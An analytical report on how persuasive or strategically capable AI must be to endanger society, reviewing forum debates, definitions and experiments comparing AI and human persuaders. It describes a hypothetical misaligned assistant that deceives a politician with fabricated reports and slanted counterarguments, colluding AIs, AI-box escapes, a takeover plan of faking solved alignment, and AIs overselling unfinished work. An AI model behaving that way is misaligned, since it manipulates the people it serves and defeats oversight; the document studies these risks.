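# How capable AI must be at persuasion or decision-making to become a major risk to society

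## The claim and the dispute about it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. It covers a chatbot that argues with a voter about taxes, a program that writes thousands of campaign messages, a companion app whose user slowly adopts its opinions, and an assistant that advises a minister. Both sound arguments and lies count as persuasion. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how capable these systems must become to endanger a whole society and not only the individuals they mislead. Some expect serious trouble only from systems that are superhuman at persuasion or decision-making. Others think much less capable systems would be enough, because people will trust useful assistants, use the same few, and get much of their picture of the world through them.

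### The politician and the adviser

A forum thread from early 2026 contains the clearest statement of the disagreement. The opening post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, is about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI assistant takes about a month to plant the false belief that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against the politician. The assistant makes the accusation openly, in its usual helpful tone. Other evidence then seems to confirm the accusation. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work for a week and leaves a lot of his job to his own AI. A think-tank report, fabricated by an AI, has compelling graphs showing that his foreign-policy advice has been consistently wrong. Many emails from constituents,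 some real and some synthetic, arrive about the issue he had said to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the assistant picks out the worst counterarguments available.

The politician also remembers wrongly dismissing the assistant's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. By the time a decision is due, the politician has learned to listen to the assistant, and half a dozen sources agree with it, though all of them trace back in some way to the same AI.

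The post claims that an AI of this kind could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dropping a trusted colleague, but not to believe that 1+1=3. It also assumes bad circumstances throughout: an AI that tries hard to plant specific falsehoods, developers who cannot reliably train that out of it, different AI models that collude, and no countermeasures.

One reader asked what level of capability the author had in mind. This commenter found the story plausible if AI is superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making. Otherwise the commenter would be surprised if it were a big deal, but had "low confidence" in this view. The main reason was that human technical advisers are often biased and have not been deadly to democracies. The commenter also doubted that developers would let AIs speak freely on the biggest questions, and asked for an example of something catastrophic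 that an AI would talk people into but ordinary human advisers would not have.

The author replied that the AIs in the post were very strong. They came from a tabletop exercise based on the forecast *AI 2027*, at a stage where AI outperforms people at every remote job and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. Such systems would presumably be at least as good as the best humans at both persuasion and decision-making. But the author doubted that the persuasion even "needs to be that good", because the AI's influence in the story comes mostly from the trust it earns by being visibly useful and from its control over the information that reaches the politician. When asked for an example, the author gave no single catastrophic decision but suggested that many smaller ones might add up to a catastrophe, perhaps including the firing of a particular adviser.

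The commenter conceded that very strong AI systems would pose a real problem if they were so competent that leaders felt tempted to defer to them on every strategic question, but thought "persuasion" was an odd name for that problem.

The two participants therefore mostly agree about the strongest systems, and the open question is about weaker ones. For those, the details of the scenario matter more than either participant acknowledged. The scenario doesn't require superhuman persuasion, since people already forge reports, fake letters and slant briefings. It may not require superhuman judgement either, because the AI was right about one bill that one politician got wrong, and a good civil servant might have been right too. But a human schemer could hardly control the briefing, the think-tank report, the inbox and the staff's own assistants all at once. If the plot depends on that, the dangerous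 ability is controlling many sources of information at the same time, which is neither of the two abilities the commenter named.

### The claim as a conditional

The threshold claim, as the commenter's remark suggests it, is a conditional with two alternatives. If AI influence is a major risk to society, then AI is superhuman at persuasion or superhuman at decision-making, or both. With H for major harm through AI influence, P for superhuman persuasion and D for superhuman decision-making:

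H → (P or D)

This is the same as saying that without P and without D there will be no H. Because the claim states a necessary condition, only major harm from AI that is below both levels would refute it. A superhuman persuader that does no harm would not refute it, and such a system may already exist. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that the best models now out-persuade expert humans in studies, but finds no sign of a matching effect in the 2026 American midterm elections or in foreign influence operations. He looked only at political and social-media persuasion. If he is right, his findings count against the view that superhuman persuasion is *sufficient* for disaster, but not against the threshold claim.

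The "or" also matters, because evidence that AI persuades no better than people is not enough to show that anyone is safe under the claim. The second alternative, about decision-making, might still hold. Somebody who fears that leaders will hand their thinking over to a brilliant AI strategist is not disputing the threshold claim, since that fear falls under the second alternative.

The claim is softer than the formula in two ways. First, the commenter spoke of being surprised, with low confidence, which is a judgement of probability. A single counterexample would refute the strict conditional but would only count against the hedged one. Second, the commenter wrote "superintelligent", which usually means far beyond human ability, while "superhuman" can mean better by any margin. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, argues that an AI only a little more persuasive than people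 could take over a country through human proxies, since Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte each did something like it. This fits the threshold claim if any margin above human ability is enough, but contradicts it if the AI must be far beyond human ability. The historical examples are a problem for both readings, because if Lenin managed with human gifts, it is not obvious why an AI with his patience and luck would need more.

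### Manipulation, deference and misalignment

Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. Recent work makes roughly this distinction, with different emphases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises that manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding, while rational persuasion uses honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) classes influence as manipulation if it deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. It treats deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) focuses more on the emotional and cognitive weaknesses that a manipulator exploits.

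These definitions are hard to apply to parts of the politician's month. The fabricated report is plain deception, but the feeble counterarguments are harder to classify, since each may be a real argument, accurately reported. The forum post's author suspects that much AI persuasion will work this way, presenting some evidence and ignoring the rest without telling an outright lie. That is manipulation under a test of awareness, but it might pass a test of whether the evidence survives rational scrutiny, because the politician can only scrutinise the material provided. The threshold claim covers both fair and unfair persuasion, so its logic does not depend on settling this question. Measurement does depend on it, because an AI that is allowed to lie shows different abilities from one that is not.

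Deference means acting on advice without judging its merits oneself. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that people who treat language models as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners may come to trust them, seek their advice and defer to them. Someone who already defers needs no convincing, so the adviser's skill at persuasion doesn't matter. That is why the commenter wanted a different name for the problem. Deference is often sensible, and most people defer to their doctors.

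Misalignment comes in degrees. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes a mundane, behavioural form in which systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. An adviser with those habits would already give a politician too rosy a picture. An AI that keeps up a month-long campaign against one man would be far more misaligned. The threshold claim also covers systems that are not misaligned, such as an obedient one used by a foreign intelligence service or a well-meaning one that is very convincing and wrong.

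### Three yardsticks for a major risk

"Major risk to society" can mean at least three things, and the threshold need not sit at the same height for each.

The lowest bar is that AI changes the outcome of an election or a policy decision. In a two-candidate race with a margin of half a percentage point, moving just over one voter in 400 from one side to the other reverses the result. People already achieve shifts of that size without AI. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) cites propaganda effects of one or two points of vote share, mostly from light exposure such as minutes of television a week. A mediocre persuader that reached enough voters could therefore change a close result, so the threshold claim looks weak by this standard. Its defenders can respond with the commenter's question about what would have happened with humans alone. If the other party's consultants would have swung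 the same votes, AI has added little. A policy may be decided by a single minister, in which case gaining that minister's trust matters far more than reaching many people.

Lasting damage to a society's ability to correct its errors happens more slowly. It occurs as the means of noticing mistakes decay, including independent newspapers, rival experts, and citizens who believe any of them. One swung election is not lasting damage of this kind, because voters can reverse the result next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the erosion of public trust in information systems among the possible effects of AI-generated manipulative content. Skill in a single conversation may matter little here compared with how many people use the same systems, and for how many years. Barnes notes that systems trained on naive customer feedback will tend to tell people what they want to hear and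 so lock in their misconceptions, even if nobody intends to persuade them. This suggests that the threshold for persuasive skill is below human level. However, harm that builds up over years also gives a society years to respond, though nobody has a good way to tell when the damage has become lasting.

The threshold claim is most convincing when the harm is humans losing control of AI. An AI would have to win over only a few people, but many of them know the danger, and they can consult each other and other systems. Persuading them repeatedly seems to require superhuman ability. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also asked what an AI would do with its new power if it still needed people to run the economy. Another reader answered that it would persuade everyone that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over afterwards. That plan requires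 patience and foresight more than persuasiveness, so it depends on the second branch of the claim. The politician's case counts against the threshold claim, because in it humans lose a little control when one sound adviser loses his job. So does the likelihood that the people closest to AI development are among its heaviest users.

### Before 2026

Two writers who took up the question before chatbots made it pressing did not treat superhuman ability as a condition for harm. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labelled speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) expected tools for persuasion to improve slowly and defences to improve as well. He predicted a real but not massive net loss in how well societies reason together, and thought even a small loss worth worrying about. A year later Barnes, drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, argued that AI could have a very large effect on opinions without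 being superhuman at persuasion, if people spent a lot of time with it. She still put the danger at perhaps a tenth of that from standard alignment failures. She gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and 30% each for two milder versions, a companion and an assistant, but called the numbers "very made-up".

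Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the phrase "superhuman persuasion" to a wide public. On 25 October 2023 he wrote on social media that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it did at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", as Lee (2023) reported for Fox News in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. He was predicting the order in which abilities would arrive and gave no estimate of harm. If he is right, the first branch of the threshold claim comes true early, while AI is still unremarkable in other ways. Two years later, accidental persuasion by AI troubled him more than an intentional takeover, according to the show notes of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, described experiments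 with 6,923 people in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans in text, although the humans could match the AI when the researchers artificially constrained it. Whether that makes Altman's prediction true depends on which humans, which medium and which aims "superhuman" refers to.

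## What "superhuman at persuasion" can mean

Writers use "superhuman" and "superpersuasion" for very different abilities. Clark put the text-chat experiments under the headline "Superpersuasion". *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes DeepDebater, a program that researches, prepares and conducts a full round of competitive policy debate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) reserved "superhuman" for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI has also called a model superhuman if it ranks at or above the 95th percentile of human replies, a level that one in twenty human replies also reaches.

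Most of these uses fit one of three readings:

- **The average reading.** AI has a larger average effect than a stated group of expert humans in one medium.
- **The best-human reading.** AI persuades better than the best humans, across media and across aims. The best human differs from task to task, so the AI has to match a fundraiser at fundraising and a diplomat at diplomacy.
- **The irresistible reading.** AI can move almost anyone to act against their own interest.

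The average-human and best-human readings compare AI with people, while the irresistible reading sets an absolute standard. An AI can far exceed the best human and still be far from irresistible. Suppose, for illustration, that the best con artist alive could persuade one prison guard in a thousand to open a cell. An AI that persuaded one in fifty would succeed twenty times as often but still fail 98% of the time.

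### A policy chat, a convert and a guard

A text chat about policy is the easiest case. AI already meets the average reading here, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants in the study typed online with a stranger for about 14 minutes. The best-human reading is harder to settle, even in this case. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, but the researchers concede that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. AI does not meet the irresistible reading. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, and the rest did not, even though agreeing would have had no consequences for them.

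Recruiting someone to a cause for life is a different task, and an average measures it badly. A preacher who fully converts one listener in a hundred and doesn't move the rest has the same average effect as a leaflet that moves all hundred by one point on a 0 to 100 scale, but only the preacher has gained a follower. An AI could therefore beat expert recruiters on the average reading without recruiting anybody. To satisfy the best-human reading, it would have to outdo the founders of religions and political movements, who worked for years and offered their followers company and status as well as arguments. The policy chats provide little evidence about lifelong recruitment, since most of their effect had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. On the irresistible reading, the AI could convert nearly any adult, including devout members of a rival faith.

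Talking a guard into a crime means asking him to act against his own interest, because he risks his job and a prison sentence. On the average reading, the AI only has to do better than the typical professional con artist, and both might fail nearly every time. On the best-human reading, it has to do better than the best con artists using whatever methods work for them, such as a forged order or a year of friendship. On the irresistible reading, almost any guard gives in, even one warned that morning.

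Experience with human persuaders gives little support to reading "superhuman" as "irresistible" in this case. Prisoners have strong reasons to talk their way out of prison, but they generally can't. In role-playing exercises known as AI-box experiments, a person playing a confined AI has persuaded the person playing its keeper to let it out, using only text. But the keepers knew that they were writing to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and that they wouldn't be releasing a dangerous machine.

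The example of the guard also raises the question of what counts as persuasion. Some forum writers include bribery and blackmail under "superpersuasion", while others mean only talk, so they can argue at length without noticing that they disagree about the definition. An offer of money is a communication, so it falls under the definition in this report, but the money may sway the person more than the words do. An informal experiment with human persuaders had this problem. A writer for Manifold, a play-money prediction market, promised to try very hard to settle one market as "no" and gave users a month to talk him into "yes". He gave in after they had pledged about $4,000 to charity, though he also mentioned guilt and one trader's side bet with his son. It's hard to say how much the users' skill at persuasion mattered. A fair comparison would give the AI and the human the same budget and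 the same secrets to use as blackmail.

### Two published scales

Two writers have proposed scales of persuasive ability. A forum post on levels of superpersuasion, written in a single day, has five levels, with the fourth split in two. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes four tiers, which Linch admits are crude. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include argument in conversation, mass persuasion, capturing attention, building relationships, deception and inventing new religions.

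| Scale | Step | Criterion | Relation to the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Subhuman | Persuades people of some things, but less well than a friend or a fairly good salesman | Below all three |
| Forum post | Ordinary human | Equals a friend who badly wants something, or the best car salesman at the local dealership | Still short of the average reading in most fields |
| Forum post | Charismatic leader | Equals the most persuasive people in history and can give people entirely new goals | AI must pass this for the best-human reading |
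| Forum post | Hypnotic, through numbers | Applies a great leader's skill to many people at once, with a message for each | Best-human only if numbers count as skill |
| Forum post | Truly hypnotic | Gets people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Beyond best-human, close to irresistible |
| Forum post | Arbitrary control | Makes people do anything their bodies can do | Beyond irresistible |
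| Linch | Median human | Equals the typical person | Below all three |
| Linch | Median professional | Equals the typical professional at the job, such as a salesperson selling | AI must pass this for the average reading |
| Linch | Peak human | Equals the best in each field, such as top comedians at comedy or Bill Clinton at political talk in person | AI must pass this for the best-human reading |
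| Linch | Genuinely superhuman | Does meaningfully better than peak humans in several important dimensions | Best-human |

The scales agree well up to the level of the most gifted humans. Above that, Linch has a single open-ended tier, while the forum post's scale continues to an AI that can move a listener's arm an inch to the left by playing a noise. That last level hardly counts as persuasion, since the listener doesn't come to believe or want anything. The post's author would be very surprised if it were possible.

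The step called hypnotic through numbers differs from the others because an AI that reaches it may be no better with any single listener than a great human leader. Its total effect is larger because it talks to everyone separately and steers all the conversations towards one goal. The scale therefore switches at this point from measuring skill to measuring skill multiplied by reach, and the meaning of the threshold claim depends on which of these "superhuman" describes.

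An AI's place on Linch's scale doesn't depend on one medium alone. Linch accepts that AI beats professionals in text chats, but still guesses that current systems are less persuasive overall than the median professional, because their effects in the world seem much smaller than one would expect from professional-level skill.

### Is there a ceiling?

No human persuader is irresistible, and many people doubt that anything could be. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself, saying "Words don't work that way." He is very probably right that ten words could not do it.

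However, few persuaders have to stop at ten. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested wrote 294 words per reply, and a typical conversation had about six replies. One such conversation a day would add up to more than 600,000 words in a year. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites people with so-called AI psychosis, some of whom have wrecked their lives after long involvement with a chatbot, as proof that existing AI can "hack" humans. These cases are some evidence that long exposure can move people against their own interests. But the author grants that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, and an irresistible persuader would have to be able to move almost everyone.

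Caplan also chose a request that would require about the greatest possible sacrifice. A forum user called trevor1 believes that some combination of 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and then that their own society is deranged. He or she thinks a superintelligence could find those words. This claim is speculation, but it is compatible with Caplan's, because people give up little by changing their opinion about wild animals, and persuading 30% of people is much easier than persuading almost anyone.

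A more general argument for a ceiling is that intelligence can't always make up for a lack of means. A chess program far stronger than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it may use only half its pieces. Likewise, an AI confined to text learns about a person only from what they type, and can influence them only through what they read. To produce an exact action, it would need to know a great deal about that person's brain, and their messages may never reveal it. Similarly, two computers can show the same picture while one runs Linux and the other Windows, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. An outside signal can put a brain into a chosen state, as when experimenters triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons. But they first had to make those neurons sensitive to light and then shine a light on the exposed brain.

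People who expect a high ceiling, or none, reply that an AI would have more to work with than a text chat. It could read much of what a person has ever written and tell each voter what that voter wants to hear, whereas a politician has to give the same speech to a whole crowd. The evidence for tailoring is modest so far. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues expect near-future gains to come less from personalisation or larger models than from prompting and additional training that help models use information better. According to the forum post that sets out the scale, true individual tailoring probably wouldn't do much better than sorting people into about a hundred types. But an assistant that has handled someone's correspondence for years would know things that no such type contains, so the question is still open. An AI could also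 use sound and images, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite a recent study of political messages in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that an AI could use personal data to simulate a person, try many arguments on the simulation, and then use the one that works best. This requires an accurate simulation. An AI that tries a million messages on a flawed one will tend to pick a message that exploits flaws the real person doesn't share. Feedback from real people would correct this, and a company that trained a model on millions of sales conversations would have plenty of it, because sales are quick to count. Feedback is harder to get for other kinds of persuasion. Someone training an AI to make converts for life would have to wait decades for the results, and an AI that practises on prison guards would not get many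 attempts before somebody noticed.

Sceptics also argue that history's great persuaders owed much to their situation. Famous politicians typically rose to power once or twice, and we have no good examples of anyone who did it repeatedly in very different political environments. Rasputin influenced the Russian imperial couple because they were isolated and believed he could heal their son, and others at court murdered him to end that influence. Steve Jobs was a legendary salesman, but mostly of computers and phones. Hypnosis seems to work on people who are willing to go along with it. If success depends this much on finding the right audience at the right moment, persuasion may have a low skill ceiling, like noughts and crosses, and extra intelligence would soon stop helping.

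*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that an AI can wait for the right moment. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opening. An AI could back many ambitious humans and then concentrate on whichever of them made progress. This is a good reason to worry about patient AI, but it gives little support to the irresistible reading, because a persuader who needs a war and many candidates is succeeding by selecting favorable moments and people. A more relevant reply is that different salesmen, preachers and cult leaders work on different people, so an AI that could use all their methods, and choose the right one for each listener, would do better than any of them. That is a strong argument for the best-human reading, but it assumes that the methods still work when a machine uses them. Another reader of the post doubted this, because words that persuade when a big, frightening man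 says them may not persuade when a child or an AI does. The same reader noted that Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games, which are not available through a chat window.

A commenter in the same discussion suggested that, because of natural selection, superhuman mathematics should arrive long before superhuman persuasion. Persuading other people has probably helped humans to have children for a very long time, while proving theorems has not, so our minds may be near the limit for persuasion but far from it for mathematics. The commenter was unsure, because AI already writes good legal arguments. Selection has presumably also made listeners hard to exploit.

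But natural selection had to work with human bodies, which speak slowly and to few people at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI outperformed the debaters they had coached, but only matched them when held to human message lengths and writing speeds. The tie is what we would expect from the argument from selection, at least for this narrow task. Humans may be close to the best possible persuaders at human speed, but an AI can work faster.

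An AI can also hold many conversations at once. Suppose it approaches *n* guards and each independently gives in with probability *p*. The chance that at least one gives in is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 87% for 200 guards with *p* at 1%. In practice guards talk to one another, and the first to report a strange request puts the rest on alert. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* was prompted by a sceptical friend who made the same point about whole societies, which notice new tricks and push back in a way that software does not. Large numbers also help only when persuading any one of the guards is enough, not when the AI has to persuade a particular minister.

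On balance, the case against irresistible persuasion through brief text is strong. It is weaker for an AI that accompanies someone for years, with sound, images and full access to their private life, because nobody has observed this. But most of the replies describe an AI that persuades more often than people do, or persuades more people at once, and none gives much reason to think it would persuade almost everyone. The arguments for a ceiling are weaker objections to the best-human reading, since an AI could be considerably more persuasive than any human and still be far below the ceiling.

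### The reading that the threshold claim needs

The more it takes to count as superhuman, the bolder the threshold claim becomes.

If "superhuman" means having a larger average effect than expert humans, the claim is trivially true, because AI already meets that condition in one medium. If AI influence caused a disaster from now on, a defender of the claim could always say that AI was already superhuman. The claim therefore doesn't help anyone judge when to start worrying.

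The irresistible reading has the opposite fault, because it sets the threshold too high. Leaving decision-making aside, it implies that AI influence can't do major harm until AI can make almost anyone act against their own interest. Hitler and Lenin couldn't do that, and it would be strange to call an AI with their persuasive ability harmless. Irresistible persuasion may well be impossible, in which case this reading implies that AI persuasion will never be a major risk.

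On the remaining reading, the best-human one, the claim could be true or false, and evidence can help show which. The dictators are a problem for the claim here too. A defender can reply that they depended on rare opportunities and that rival persuaders usually keep one another in check, so an AI no better than the best of them would be just one more competitor. An opponent can reply that the AI would amount to a million competitors, all working for the same side.

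The best-human reading still needs two changes. First, it should measure skill with each person and leave the number of people reached to be counted separately. Otherwise any popular chatbot would be superhuman because of the size of its audience, and the claim would again be trivially true. Second, Linch's phrase "several important dimensions" is more sensible than "across media and aims", provided that the important dimensions are those on which the harm in question depends. Read literally, "across media and aims" would exclude an AI that outdid every human in text, in speech and in year-long campaigns but told worse jokes than the best comedians, and any harm that AI did would refute the claim on a technicality. For a close election, the important dimension might be brief contact with strangers, which is roughly what the experiments measure. In the forum story, the AI's rival is the politician's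 longtime adviser, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that an advantage over persuaders who are strangers may not extend to those whom people already know and trust.

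## How AI compares with human persuaders in experiments

To compare AI and human persuaders fairly, researchers must randomly assign listeners to one or the other, give both persuaders the same task, and measure listeners' opinions before and after. They also need humans who are good at persuading. Two large studies of political chatbots, published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025, tested only AI, so they show how far it can shift people's opinions but not whether a person would have done better. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners in total.

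### The contest with laypeople, canvassers and debaters

The listeners were adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first three experiments, each listener answered three questions, on a scale from 0 to 100, about one of ten British policy proposals. A program then matched them at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. After two to ten turns, they answered the same questions again. An effect of 5 points means listeners ended up, on average, 5 points closer to the persuader's side than people who had the neutral chat.

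The AI persuaders were six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the policy debates, the researchers told the models to argue mainly by supplying information, because earlier work had found this instruction most effective.

The researchers tried hard to find strong human opponents. The 87 "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth in a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and they voted on which policies everyone would argue about. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the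 better they did relative to AI. These bonuses totalled about £159 per debater.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
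| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same 56 | £30 | 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every human group in these conversations. It beat the debaters by 4.6 points, a larger gap than the 3.6 points by which the debaters beat the random laypeople.

The lead held on all ten policies, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners that the researchers analysed separately. It was larger among people who initially opposed the proposal. AI also beat humans who relied more on stories, open questions or the listener's own values than on facts. Persuaders reported doing this in 71% of the human conversations. AI's lead over these conversations was 6.0 points, and they were no more persuasive than those in which humans relied on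 facts.

No individual human outperformed AI either. The highest estimate for any one person, a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI's. But a typical debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person's ability precisely, so the statistical method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, while chance alone would produce about 16. The data therefore contain no sign of anyone more persuasive than AI, but the experiments could have missed someone slightly better.

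### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The researchers invited the debaters back to test whether they could learn from the AI, as board game players have improved by studying machines that beat them. The 43 who returned spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made about 50% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect on listeners rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

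AI's lead over the debaters narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. The table gives 4.6 rather than 6.0 because it compares the debaters with AI's average across all three policy experiments, while the 6.0 figure compares them only with the AI conversations in their own experiment. Comparing 4.6 with 4.1 may therefore understate the effect of the coaching.

The researchers then tried the opposite approach and handicapped the AI. A debater's reply had about 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the restricted version, the AI had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 51 words. The models obeyed the length limit only loosely, so the researchers reset it every day. If *E* is the length they were aiming for, *M* the model's average so far, and *p* the share of conversations already finished, the next day's target was

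(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

For example, if a model had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its target for the rest would be (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring its overall average back to 51.

Under these limits, AI lost its whole lead. The difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), while the unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points. AI had been ahead of the champions because of its throughput, the amount of text or information a persuader delivers per unit of time.

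### Why more words persuade

The restriction made the AI write less and also kept people waiting. The experiment can't separate the two effects, but the listeners' ratings suggest that the missing information mattered more than the delay. When the AI had to be brief, listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only about half as much, and the AI seemed more human to them.

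Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the fact-checkable claims persuaders made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

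The evidence that throughput matters is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims does. The researchers imposed the limits on length and speed, so they can be confident that the limits caused the drop. They did not assign the number of claims, and persuaders who make many claims may differ from others in other ways. It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, or listeners may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility is the most worrying, because a long list would then help a bad case just as much.

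Some of the difference in throughput came from the rules of the experiment. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI-written text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The researchers concede that these rules may have slowed the humans down. A campaign worker with a file of good prepared answers could send 300 words almost as fast as an AI, though the answers would fit the conversation less well. The experiments therefore compare AI with people who write everything on the spot, which a professional campaign wouldn't have to do.

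### Donations to Save the Children

Because people lose nothing by changing an answer on a scale, the fourth experiment measured donations instead. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation of about ten minutes. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what a donation would concretely achieve, because earlier work had found that giving people a lot of information, though very effective at changing opinions, is less effective at getting them to act.

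Compared with a neutral chat, talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and talking with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, by 6 percentage points, but the bigger difference was in how much the donors gave. Listeners also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to.

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, described AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the later version describes it as more than three times as effective. Both ratios are very uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio might be under two or over ten. The difference between AI and the canvassers, 14.7 pence, is estimated more precisely, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Canvassers usually talk to people rather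 than type, so the format favoured the AI. The stakes were also low, since participants could lose at most a pound, which the researchers had just given them.

### Why earlier studies found a tie

AI has only recently taken a clear lead over human persuaders. The first systems tested against professional debaters lost. A 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found AI and human communicators equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI somewhat worse at changing intentions. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, debated 20 experienced humans in 100 Oxford-style debates. It won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. However, the judges rated the quality of the performance, which can be high even if the speaker changes nobody's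 mind.

The most careful summary of research on newer language models also found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. A *g* of 0.2 usually counts as small. The average was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so any overall advantage for either side was tiny.

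This average is a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and 5 of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In 7 of the 12, participants only read a single message. Chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between the results, which suggests that the studies were measuring rather different things. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together, AI did much better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. However, the same analysis also found GPT-3 more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. It had only 12 results to fit. All the GPT-3 comparisons used single messages and all the Claude comparisons used conversations, so the effects of model and format are almost impossible to separate. Hölbling and colleagues warn against relying on this analysis.

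The *Science* study of 76,977 British adults, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, provides better evidence on format. It found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear benefit from interaction in two American studies. The British experiments probably deserve more weight because they were far larger, though the topics and country also differed.

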